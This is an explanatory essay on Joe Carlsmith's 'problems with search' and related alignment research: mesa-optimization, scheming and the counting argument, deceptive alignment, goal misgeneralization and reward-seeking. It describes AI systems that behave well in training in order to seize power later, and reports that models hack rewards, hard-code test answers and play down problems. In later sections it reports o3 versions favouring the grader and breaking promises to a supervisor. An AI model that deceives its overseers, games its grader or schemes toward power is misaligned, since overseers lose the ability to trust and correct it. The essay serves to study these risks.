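# Carlsmith's "problems with search": when training produces AI systems with unintended objectives

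## What Carlsmith means by problems with search

Joe Carlsmith (2021) uses the term "problems with search" in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for one way the training of an AI system can go wrong. Developers usually train a system by scoring its behaviour and favouring whatever scores well. A system can score well while aiming at something other than what the score measures, even when the score measures exactly what the developers want.

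Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to examine the case for fearing that AI systems could permanently take power from humanity. His argument has six premises about the years up to 2070. First, it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful, make plans and understand what power would do for them. Second, people will have strong incentives to build them. Third, it will be much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do but still look attractive to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems will seek power and do great damage. Fifth, this will grow until humanity has permanently lost power. Sixth, that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning it will destroy humanity's long-term potential. Problems with search belong to the third premise.

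Carlsmith has since restated the argument twice. He gave a plainer version in a March 2022 talk, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2023), he announced a text less than half as long as the original, written for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. In that text's conclusion, he hedges this premise, finding it "quite plausible" that people will have difficulty keeping such systems from seeking power.

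### The systems and failures in question

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". An advanced system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. A planning system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It is strategically aware if that model is good enough to represent what gaining or keeping power over people would achieve. Such a system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans but is not strategically aware, because its model of the world covers only the game.

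Carlsmith deliberately uses "objective" loosely. A system has an objective if it behaves so much like a planner with a certain aim that people can predict its actions by assuming that aim. The objective need not be a formula stored inside the system, so the search problem does not depend on any particular theory of how neural networks represent objectives.

Misaligned behaviour is unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. Suppose a system built to make money on the stock market loses money because it misjudged a share price. The designer did not intend the loss, but the behaviour is not misaligned, because the system was pursuing the right objective and did it badly. In the talk, Carlsmith compares a misaligned system to an employee who cleverly steals from the company, rather than one who gives a bad presentation. He admits in the report that he has no rigorous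 account of which failures come from objectives and which do not, and that the two will sometimes be hard to distinguish.

Most misaligned behaviour would not threaten humanity. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity only to town A, though its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. That could do serious harm, but the system is not trying to take over more computers or resist the engineers who come to fix it. Carlsmith worries about misaligned power-seeking ("PS"). As an empirical matter, he expects misaligned behaviour in APS systems to lead to it, since power helps with almost any objective and a strategically aware planner is in a position to notice this. A grid system might still plan cleverly for town A without ever considering seizing anything, and training might even instil that habit, though to him this feels like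 "a delicate dance".

A system is fully PS-aligned if it does not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any physically possible input. An input is information the system receives through the channels its designers intended. Rewriting the network's internal numbers does not count as an input, and Carlsmith compares this to a soldier, whose loyalty need not withstand brain surgery. A system is practically PS-aligned if it avoids misaligned power-seeking on the inputs it will actually receive. People ultimately need practical alignment, and full alignment would guarantee it without anyone having to foresee or control what the system encounters.

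Designers who fall short of full alignment must give the system objectives that cause no trouble on some set of inputs, and must keep the system within that set. The larger the set, the less this restriction matters. Problems with search make it harder to give the system such objectives, and also make it hard to know how far the safe set extends.

### Training as search

A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, developers run it on a set of inputs, score what it does by an evaluation criterion, change the parameters to improve the score, and repeat. The usual method is gradient descent, which calculates which way a tiny change to each parameter would improve the score, then adjusts them all slightly in those directions. Evolution works more crudely, by varying the candidates and keeping those that do well. Carlsmith counts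 both as search because both find a system that scores well among a vast range of possible ones, without anybody setting its objective directly.

A little notation makes the weak point visible. Let f be the system, θ its parameters, and x₁ to xₙ the training inputs. Let R be the evaluation criterion, which gives a mark to each pairing of an input with what the system did. The training score is then the average mark:

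S(θ) = (1/n) × [R(x₁, f(x₁; θ)) + … + R(xₙ, f(xₙ; θ))]

This score depends on the parameters only through the system's behaviour on the n training inputs. Two systems that behave identically on those inputs get the same score, even if they have different goals and would act differently on other inputs.

Engineers design a bridge or a plane part by part from physical principles they understand, so they can predict how it will behave in new conditions. Developers of a neural network choose its architecture, its size, the training process and the criterion, but much of the result is still a black box to them. They have to experiment on it to find out what it can do and how it is likely to act.

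### Wrong criterion, wrong objective

Carlsmith calls his other general worry about objectives "problems with proxies". A proxy is something that tends to accompany what the designers want but can occur without it. In one of his examples, developers trained an AI system to complete a boat race and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the way. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. In another, people gave a system feedback on a grasping task, and it learned to move its hand so that it looked to them as if it was holding the object.

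Carlsmith grants that such failures are generally easy to fix in weak systems on a narrow range of inputs. He expects them to become harder to fix as systems improve, because capable systems are useful for finding solutions that people would not have thought of, and nobody can check in advance whether an unforeseen solution that satisfies the proxy will also achieve the real goal. His main example in the talk is human approval. A rating of ten out of ten from a person is decent evidence that a system behaved well, until the system can deceive the person or manipulate their preferences.

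The boat agent circled because its score rewarded circling, and a criterion that rewarded completing the course would have scored the circling lower. Carlsmith claims that even if a criterion fully captures the behaviour the designers want, selecting systems by it, without directly controlling their objectives, may produce one that is not "intrinsically motivated by the criteria in question". The system may instead have another objective that coincided with good performance during selection but leads to unintended behaviour on other inputs. For example, an agent trained only in mazes whose exits are marked with a green arrow might come to seek the arrow instead of the exit. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans want sex and use birth control.

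A system is "intrinsically" motivated by a criterion if it pursues good performance on it for its own sake. This matters to the claim because a system that performs well only as a means to another goal has no reason to continue once good performance stops serving that goal.

A system can have both problems at once, and Carlsmith calls the search problem an "additional" one. Training on human ratings could produce both, because the raters' approval is an imperfect proxy for good behaviour and the trained system may not be aiming at approval either. A better criterion would then fix the first problem but not the second.

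Carlsmith uses "proxy" for both the criterion designers choose and the goals a system acquires, so the difference between them is easy to miss. In the report's discussion of proxies, the word refers to an objective or measure that designers supply. A page later he uses "proxy goals" for the objectives that a selected system may acquire, and in the talk he uses the same phrase for the human desires for sex, food and status. Designers choose their criterion and can inspect it, but an acquired goal forms inside the system without anyone choosing it, and the designers may not know it is there.

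### Why a perfect criterion is not enough

A system selected by a criterion that fully captures the intended behaviour should behave as intended on the inputs where the criterion was applied, but the criterion may have no influence on its behaviour elsewhere. For example, "reach the exit" is a faultless criterion for a maze, and an agent that ran to a green arrow in some other corner would fail it. But if every arrow in training stood at an exit, that failure never occurred, so gradient descent had nothing to correct.

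Adding mazes with the arrow in the wrong place can help, and Carlsmith's possible remedies include deliberately searching for inputs that expose bad objectives. Wider coverage can produce practical alignment on more inputs, whether or not the underlying objective is the right one. But he doubts whether training can ever cover what an APS system will meet. The world changes, partly through the system's own actions. And if deployment gives the system more real influence than it had in training, a sophisticated enough agent might recognise the difference.

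Carlsmith's fuzzy line between objectives and competence creates a further difficulty in the maze example. An agent that wants to reach the exit, but wrongly believes that arrows always mark exits, would also run to the arrow. By his definitions, that is a mistake, not misalignment. One failed run is not enough to distinguish the two. It would help to observe the agent after it has had the chance to learn that the arrow misleads, because an agent that wants the exit should then start to ignore the arrow.

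### Understanding people without sharing their aims

Carlsmith thinks AI systems will probably come to understand fuzzy ideas such as helpfulness, or what a person would want, because this understanding makes them more capable. He expects it to help in various ways, but it would still be difficult to get a system to pursue what people want for its own sake. He takes this last point from the philosopher Toby Ord.

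Carlsmith imagines people training sophisticated agents to get bananas in a complex environment where success requires an accurate model of human beings. These agents might come to know better than their trainers what the trainers mean by "aligned behaviour". They might even behave that way whenever someone gives them bananas for it, but their objective could still be bananas. Knowing what people want helps a system pursue almost any objective that involves dealing with people, so a high score is good evidence that the system knows what people want but much weaker evidence about its objective.

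Paying in bananas could work for a while, and Carlsmith points out that human society relies heavily on such incentives. A company can hire a contractor who cares only about his own income, provided that it pays him for the work and keeps him away from its bank account. This becomes less reliable if the contractor gets better at hacking or at not getting caught. Understanding people well also helps a system that sets out to deceive them.

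### Which methods it covers, and how often it arises

In the talk, Carlsmith says that the search problem arises with "a specific class of techniques", those in which designers set some criteria and then select for an agent that does well by them. The class includes simulated evolution and gradient descent, which was used in much of machine learning in 2021 and is still used to train today's large models. Writing a program's objective by hand falls outside the class, although the programmer may still write down a bad proxy. So would some hypothetical methods, such as setting an objective by editing a network's parameters directly, or stating it in an English sentence that the system would interpret sensibly and pursue for its own sake. He insists that the difficulty of alignment depends on the techniques available at the time.

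Developers who rely on search might give up on instilling exactly the right objective and settle for a system with some broader property, such as caring only about the near future (which Carlsmith calls myopia), never lying, or avoiding actions with a large impact. But selecting systems by score doesn't give developers direct control over these properties either. Carlsmith thinks myopia may be easier to cause and check for than most other properties, because it is a coarse feature of an objective.

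Carlsmith writes that it is an "open empirical question" how often selection produces the wrong objective. He therefore concludes only that practical PS-alignment across many situations "seems harder" to ensure if the available techniques select systems by an external criterion and give designers little direct control over the systems' objectives. An experiment that bears on the empirical question has to test a trained system on inputs its training did not cover, and give some reason to attribute any failure to the system's objective rather than to a mistaken belief or a lack of skill.

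## Why selecting for good behaviour can produce other objectives

Suppose developers train an agent on 1,000 mazes, each with a green arrow at its exit. An agent that wants to reach the exit scores 100%. So does an agent that wants to reach the arrow, because the two are always in the same place. The score doesn't distinguish between these agents, so which one training produces depends on the training method's inductive biases, its tendencies to find some solutions more readily than others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a more practical example, in which the same rewards could teach a coding system to want either to write good code or to have people deploy its code.

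The developers could move the arrow away from the exit in 10 of the mazes. The exit-seeker still scores 100%, while the arrow-seeker fails in those 10 and scores 99%. The score now slightly favours the exit-seeker, but the arrow may be much easier to learn, because it is a patch of one colour, whereas recognising an exit could require working out which gaps in the walls lead outside. Further training would keep correcting the 10 failures, but it might only teach the agent an exception, such as ignoring arrows in the middle of a maze, and leave it seeking arrows everywhere else. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how training data shape AI models, argues that a shortcut that works on most training inputs can need fewer effective parameters than the intended objective, so training may favour the shortcut even if the data fully specify the right behaviour.

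A third agent cares nothing for exits or arrows and wants to run a factory. It understands that developers deploy only agents that do well, and it expects to have more opportunities once it is deployed. So it finds the exit of every maze that it takes for a test, wherever the arrow is. Testing on more varied mazes will expose the arrow-seeker but not this agent. An APS system could reason this way, but a simple maze program could not, because the reasoning requires knowledge of its own training.

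### Why training might favour another objective

Carlsmith gives three reasons to take such outcomes seriously. One is that a goal that merely correlates with the selection criterion may be simpler, and so easier to learn. Humans had no concept of genes until very recently, so evolution could hardly have produced people whose explicit goal was to pass them on. It was much easier to produce people who cared about injury, sex and power. Carlsmith adds that it might help to start with agents that are already sophisticated.

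Developers of today's language models first train them on a vast amount of human writing, which teaches them concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before later training shapes their behaviour. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), counts this as an important difference from evolution. He thinks models are more likely to be motivated by these concepts if they acquire them early, though understanding a concept doesn't guarantee that a model will be motivated by it. The argument from simplicity is therefore weaker for language models than for evolved animals.

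Another reason is that some goals provide faster feedback. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player must make a long series of correct moves to find the keys and leave a level. An agent rewarded only for leaving will almost never receive a reward, so it has little to learn from. It helps to reward the agent for finding things on the screen that it cannot predict well, which works like curiosity. Similarly, an agent that enjoys each step towards a green arrow could learn faster than one that cares only about getting out. But people add the curiosity reward on purpose, so the example shows only that such a goal is useful for learning, not that training will produce one unprompted.

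Carlsmith's remaining reason is that many different objectives would motivate a strategically aware system, like the would-be factory manager, to behave well in training, since good behaviour leads to deployment and more influence. Few objectives amount to wanting to behave well for its own sake. Training that selects only for good behaviour may therefore be more likely to find a system that behaves well as a means to something else.

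### Counting the possible objectives

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, develops this last reason into what he calls the counting argument. A "schemer" is an AI system that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Suppose training rewards a system for the gold coins it collects during an episode, roughly the period over which training pushes it to do well. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score highly. It has to want the coins, something that goes very closely with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want to maximise paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time, and any of these goals would give it a reason to collect coins for now. More of the possible systems that score well are therefore schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

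The argument assumes that scheming is a good strategy, but Carlsmith is unsure that it is. Behaving well might not stop training from changing the system's goals. The system might also be unlikely to gain enough power later to justify the wait.

Carlsmith also has doubts about the counting argument. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a car, but people can build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. He imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the options, 100 steps are enough to overcome those odds, and a very large training run might have more than a million steps. But this only works if something in training favours other goals over schemer-like ones. In the maze example, the exit-seeker and the would-be factory manager get the same score, so the score alone can't separate them.

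Training may favour systems that don't scheme, partly because scheming takes extra reasoning. A schemer has to work out why good behaviour serves its long-term goal and keep checking for chances to defect, which could harm its performance. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs any benefit from having a simpler goal, especially as schemers also need detailed concepts of honesty and human values. Developers could increase the disadvantage by putting systems under time pressure. The argument fits his 2021 suggestion that once systems are sophisticated enough to understand a criterion, those that perform best on it may be the ones that want to meet it for its own sake.

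In the end, Carlsmith relies on his "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a system to end up as a schemer and still score well, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this is informal and unprincipled. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a system that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and was trained with the standard methods of the time on long, varied tasks.

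Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks almost always "overfit", matching their training examples without learning a pattern that holds for new ones. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. A function that gets those 992 right could give any of 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008, so nearly all functions that fit the training data are useless at addition. Yet the trained networks do solve new problems.

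Training can find bad solutions if it is designed to. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though bad networks were nearby in parameter space. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possible networks is a poor guide to which ones training finds. They think the hazy version of the counting argument fails for the same reason, since people could once have said that there were "lots of ways" to overfit.

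Carlsmith answers that it would have been reasonable to worry about overfitting before anyone knew how networks behaved. The discovery that training avoids overfitting is evidence against scheming only if the same bias also works against schemers, and he sees no clear reason why it should. A schemer pursues the same goal during training and afterwards, and an arrow-seeker also follows one simple rule everywhere. The addition networks show that training favours regular patterns over arbitrary ones, but "go to the arrow" is as regular as "go to the exit".

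Belrose and Pope also briefly suggest some biases that would work against schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices subtle signs that it could escape. Carlsmith accepts that good evidence of such biases would matter much more than counting. The counting argument is a reason not to infer a system's objective from its score, but not a reliable way to calculate how likely a bad objective is. By 2025, he was criticising the general complaint that too many functions fit the training data, because it ignores how well machine learning often generalises.

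### What evolution can show

Human evolution is a real case of search producing agents with objectives of their own. People use birth control, and some stay childless for the sake of a career. Ben Garfinkel, reviewing Carlsmith's report in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, finds the analogy only a little concerning. He would worry more if evolution had inevitably given humans a single-minded drive to pass on their genes, since this would suggest that developers had little freedom to shape an AI system's objectives. Carlsmith replies that the example is meant only to show that selecting for success on some criterion need not produce a system that tries to succeed on it. Most men, for example, do not try to donate sperm, though doing so could spread their genes.

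Carlsmith is right about this, and one clear case shows that the failure is possible. But it doesn't show how often the failure will happen in AI training, where developers can choose the data and the criterion and change both when they see a problem.

His other example of evolved agents is weaker. David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated the evolution of agents in a world with predators, where trees provided a place to hide. Carlsmith had not looked into the experiment himself and relied on a description by the writer Brian Christian. By this account, the agents became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve to death rather than leave them. Ackley called this "tree senility". The survey *Learning and evolution* cites the pair's 1991 paper for the idea that evolution can turn what an agent senses into reward signals that the agent generates for itself. An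 inherited signal of this kind could make trees attractive even where they no longer help. But if the agents could no longer reproduce, starving probably had little or no effect on how many descendants they left. They died pursuing an acquired goal, but they hardly failed by the criterion that had selected them. Birth control is a better example because it directly reduces the number of descendants.

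Garfinkel has another doubt about drawing lessons from human behaviour. Violence and manipulation often helped our ancestors to reproduce. Based on the highest estimates of violent death he remembers, people who passed on their genes may have committed about a quarter of a murder each, on average. AI developers would virtually never reward opportunistic murder, and they could regularly reward a system for letting people switch it off. Even with our evolutionary history, most people would refuse to kill an acquaintance with their bare hands to achieve something they cherished. Garfinkel can easily imagine AI systems having the same reaction to many ways of seizing power.

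Carlsmith calls this possibility one of his main sources of optimism, but he is unsure how well such an aversion would hold up as systems became more capable. A system that had learned not to kill people might freeze them instead. Developers also cannot simply train a system to avoid every kind of power, since they want it to keep running and learn useful things.

### Doubts about "objectives"

Garfinkel also thinks that talk of "objectives" makes harmless systems seem harder to build than they are. He describes a couch potato who plays video games, runs errands and occasionally sees friends. This person plans and understands what power is, but has no grand ambitions. He compares building this person out of objectives, each pursued with extreme force, to strapping thousands of powerful rockets to an object and hoping it stays still. He would rather talk about a system's behaviour and the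 processes that shape it.

Carlsmith agrees that the idea of pursuing objectives could be misleading. But he thinks couch potatoes do have objectives, and would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. He worries more about a couch potato who is also far better than any human at science, hacking and persuasion, though he grants that some excellent scientists are rather like couch potatoes in other respects.

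An arrow-seeker and an exit-seeker behave differently once the arrow moves, so Carlsmith's loose sense of "objective" is enough to distinguish them. The example of the would-be factory manager relies more on the idea of an objective, because the manager behaves well only as part of a plan for something else. Belrose and Pope, who regard goals as a way of describing patterns of behaviour, find such hidden motives much less plausible. They give the example of a frog that snaps at flies. If nearly every small black dot around it is a fly, evolution cannot make the frog aim at flies rather than dots, but it doesn't need to, because the frog only has to behave well in the situations it is likely to meet. This is close to Carlsmith's standard of practical alignment, though he thinks it would be very difficult to keep the situations an APS system meets almost identical to those in its training.

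Garfinkel also raises a doubt about systems made of many parts. Thousands of separate networks might together do the work of an engineering company, much as thousands of people and programs built the International Space Station. Any serious misalignment might then come more from how the networks interact than from how developers trained each one, and the history of institutions could be a better guide than evolution. Carlsmith thinks this point is important, but he expects much of the useful thinking to happen inside the individual networks if people cannot program it by hand. Each network would then still have the search problem, though developers might be able to limit it by giving the networks only short-term goals.

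### How wrong the objective has to be

Garfinkel accepts that training can teach the wrong rule. In his example, developers penalise a system for going through doors marked "EXIT" in green paint, and it later walks through a door marked "EXIT" in red. But he thinks this is very different from conquering the world. He argues that only a tiny share of possible behaviours would lead to successful conquest, so a system is very unlikely to learn one through a random generalisation error. Training would have to be strongly biased towards such behaviour, and he sees no obvious reason to expect that.

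Carlsmith replies that he worries less about developers rewarding visibly bad behaviour than about them rewarding good behaviour that comes from bad motives. Someone training a scientific AI system might accidentally give it the goal of learning as much as possible. Once the system understood its situation, it could decide to behave well until nobody could stop it. Rewarding that behaviour would strengthen the plan behind it. He concedes that this is "a pretty specific kind of story", but says he would feel much better if he knew it would never happen.

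Carlsmith's 2025 essay gives more weight to the gap that Garfinkel described. He wrote it shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, partly to criticise Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that current methods will produce AI systems with a messy mix of strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training, and that a superintelligent system with such drives would take over the world. Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that the drives will be strange. But he argues that this implies only that the systems will behave oddly on some inputs, while people need them to avoid catastrophic behaviour on the dangerous inputs they will actually receive.

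Carlsmith imagines one system that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The second system has the wrong objective, but it may still refuse to lie in the cases that matter. Two honest people may also disagree about strange hypothetical cases. He expects small errors to be more dangerous in a system that tries to bring about the best possible long-term future, because it will search for the most extreme way to satisfy its mistaken goal. A rule against lying works more like a filter on the system's actions.

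Carlsmith still finds it "extremely scary" to rely on powerful systems whose motives people do not understand. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from earlier in 2025, treats deceptive alignment as its greatest concern. In deceptive alignment, a system knowingly pursues a different long-term goal and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. Of the factors that could lead to this, the paper is least certain whether training will produce undesirable long-term goals.

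### Finding the wrong objective in time

Carlsmith suggested in 2021 that developers could search for inputs that reveal bad objectives. In 2025 he observed that a determined tester could have used this method to show that our ancestors did not value reproductive fitness for its own sake. He recommends keeping some of these tests out of training. If the developers in the maze example train on all 10 mazes with a moved arrow, they can no longer learn much about what the agent wants from a perfect score on those mazes.

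Tests have a more basic limit, which Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes" in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025). Developers can test a system on far more safe inputs than anyone could try on a human being, but they cannot safely give it a real chance to take over the world to see whether it would refuse. They have to predict this from its behaviour in other situations, and a schemer would be trying to mislead them.

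In 2021 he also suggested reading a system's objectives from its internal states. This could distinguish the exit-seeker from the would-be factory manager even if they behaved identically in every test. In 2025 he still listed the difficulty of understanding these internal processes among the main obstacles to safe AI, and he warned that superhuman systems might think in concepts that people cannot grasp.

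## Inner alignment, mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization

Much of the vocabulary for unintended objectives is older than Carlsmith's report. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered what could go wrong if a neural network learned to perform optimization itself. Carlsmith calls their paper the central inspiration for his discussion of search, though he does not assume their set-up.

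### Optimization inside a trained network

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, training can make an image classifier very accurate without the classifier doing any search.

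Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer and its evaluation criterion the base objective. The network it finds may also be an optimizer, for example if it predicts the results of several plans and chooses the one it ranks highest. Such a network is a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word that they translate as "below", and the standard by which it ranks plans is its mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever happened to produce good performance in training.

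Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers intend, and inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. These correspond roughly to Carlsmith's "problems with proxies" and "problems with search", respectively.

A mesa-optimizer is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not on all the data it might encounter later. The arrow-seeking maze agent would be pseudo-aligned if it worked by internal search. In a new maze, it would navigate just as skilfully but to the wrong place.

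Deceptive alignment is a kind of pseudo-alignment in which the system understands the base objective but pursues it only as a means to another end. More training may not correct this. If the system cooperates fully, its real objective has almost no effect on its outputs, so training does little to change that objective, which Hubinger and colleagues describe as "crystallizing".

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also considers what long training on varied tasks might produce. Suppose the base objective rewards readable code. One system might want readable code for its own sake, while a deceptively aligned system would write it only to protect some other goal. A "corrigibly aligned" system would want to satisfy the base objective, whatever that turned out to be, and would use its knowledge of training to work out the details. It might be simpler than a system with the whole objective built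 in, because it could learn parts of the objective from its surroundings. But it would follow the base objective, which may not be what the programmers intended.

### What Carlsmith leaves out

Carlsmith's argument requires a system that plans towards objectives, but the system doesn't have to run an explicit internal search. A network might have learned thousands of habits that together produce well-planned behaviour, with no single objective stored anywhere. Hubinger and colleagues would say that this network has no mesa-objective, so the inner alignment problem, as they define it, does not arise. Carlsmith could still say that the network has the wrong objective, in his loose sense of the word.

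That sense is closer to what Hubinger and colleagues call a behavioural objective, which is the objective a system's behaviour appears to pursue. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. Carlsmith's version therefore still applies if today's networks turn out not to contain mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers might avoid the inner alignment problem by preventing mesa-optimizers from forming, but this solution is less reliable under Carlsmith's version, because a network without internal search could still plan well enough to pose the risk he describes. His version is also looser, so it gives researchers less idea of what to look for inside a network.

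In 2020, Hubinger proposed calling an agent "intent aligned" if the optimal policy for its behavioural objective is aligned with humans. This definition doesn't mention internal search, but it requires imagining the agent's objective pursued perfectly. Carlsmith doubts that such perfect pursuit is generally well defined. He is sceptical that there is a single omnipotent version of himself ("omnipotent Joe"), let alone of his mother's dog. His own notion of practical alignment doesn't require imagining perfect pursuit.

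### Competence without the intended goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. In the standard example, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a famous case of a model producing "the right outputs for the wrong reasons".

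This is a clear problem with search, because the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. Also in 2022, Shah and colleagues drew the general lesson that a correct specification does not guarantee a correct goal.

Researchers identify goal misgeneralization by a system's behaviour in new situations, so it need not involve planning, let alone seeking power. The CoinRun agent could just have a habit of running right. A related failure does not even require a goal. Højmark and colleagues mention a program for diagnosing pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray rather than signs of the disease. Carlsmith's search problem can therefore occur in systems far simpler than the APS systems he worries about.

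During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so the goal of running right worked as well for the CoinRun agent as the intended goal of reaching the coin. The experiment shows that an unintended goal can arise without anyone deliberately training for it, but not how often ordinary training data will fail to distinguish such a goal from the intended one.

### Traits that spread without a reward

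*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines how selection for one trait can increase another. It starts with a very simple policy, a table that gives the probability of each action for each prompt. The researchers rewarded only the quality of an action. They also gave actions a trait that did not affect the reward, and varied its correlation with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

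The researchers predicted these changes with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, it is:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z)

Here z measures the trait, w is relative success, scaled so that its average is 1, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and that 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones contain flattery. If a round of training increases the share of correct answers from 50% to 60%, the share of flattering answers rises from 60% to 64%, even though nobody rewarded flattery. This process could not produce flattery if no answer contained it to begin with.

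The table isolates the mechanism behind a problem with search, since the reward correctly measures quality and another trait spreads anyway. But that trait is not an objective, and the experimenters chose its correlation with quality. In a real model, researchers would have to find out which traits accompany good performance.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general method for this, called Trait Selection Decomposition. The method quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for what it does. It could apply to either of Carlsmith's problems, because a trait may spread when a faulty criterion rewards it directly or when it accompanies what a good criterion rewards.

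### Cheating and wanting a reward

Language models often exploit mistakes in how developers score them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training environments with deliberate loopholes, such as a faulty measure of success or a chance for the model to tamper with its reward. Models often learned to exploit these loopholes. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models also routinely write the expected test answers into their code or play down problems with their work. When the scoring rewards such behaviour, the behaviour reflects a problem with proxies and is little evidence of whether the model wants a high score.

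*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) therefore distinguishes reward hacking, which is getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, from reward-seeking, which is working out what would earn a high reward and acting accordingly. The boat that drove in circles was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a reward to seek. Conversely, a reward-seeking model might do what its designers want for the wrong reason, for example by deciding not to cheat on a programming test because it expects the grader to notice.

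### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that wants to write good code and a model that wants to please its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards good code. Højmark and colleagues found a way to separate them. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes how they trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented news articles, company memos and other documents. One copy read that the automated grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks and calculated:

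grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate of comprehensions when users prefer them)

If the copies used comprehensions in 80% and 30% of their answers, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap.

The researchers set two parties against each other because an earlier version of the test had failed. In that version, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents claiming that European law favoured comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support European law, so it wrote comprehensions to please them. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise it as a test.

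The researchers tested the method on three models, each trained to please a different party: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, not to the method.

They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a single run of reinforcement learning without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader, though the increase was clear on some sets and small or uncertain on others. The models' preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little, so they had not simply become more responsive to authority.

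Another test concerned honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, depending on what the documents had taught it.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
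| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise in nearly 87% of cases before it read any documents, so its lying did not come from the documents. It almost stopped lying when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, but learning that the leadership wanted honesty made little difference when the grader rewarded the opposite. A similar pattern appeared in a test that pressured the model to falsify reports.

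### Which problem reward-seeking belongs to

A reward-seeker is hard to classify because it has, in one sense, adopted the criterion. Suppose a grader accepts only correct and honestly documented code, which is exactly what the developers want. A model whose goal is to write such code and a model whose goal is the grader's approval will both get perfect scores. If the developers then use them without a grader, the first will keep writing good code, but the second will no longer have a reason to. Since the criterion was perfect, this is a problem with search. Højmark and colleagues likewise warn that a model could generalise badly from a perfect grader to situations without one.

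Now suppose the grader also accepts code that hides its errors. The approval-seeker will hide errors if that helps its score, but training may also teach a model that never thinks about graders to hide them. The problem here is the proxy, which a better grader could fix.

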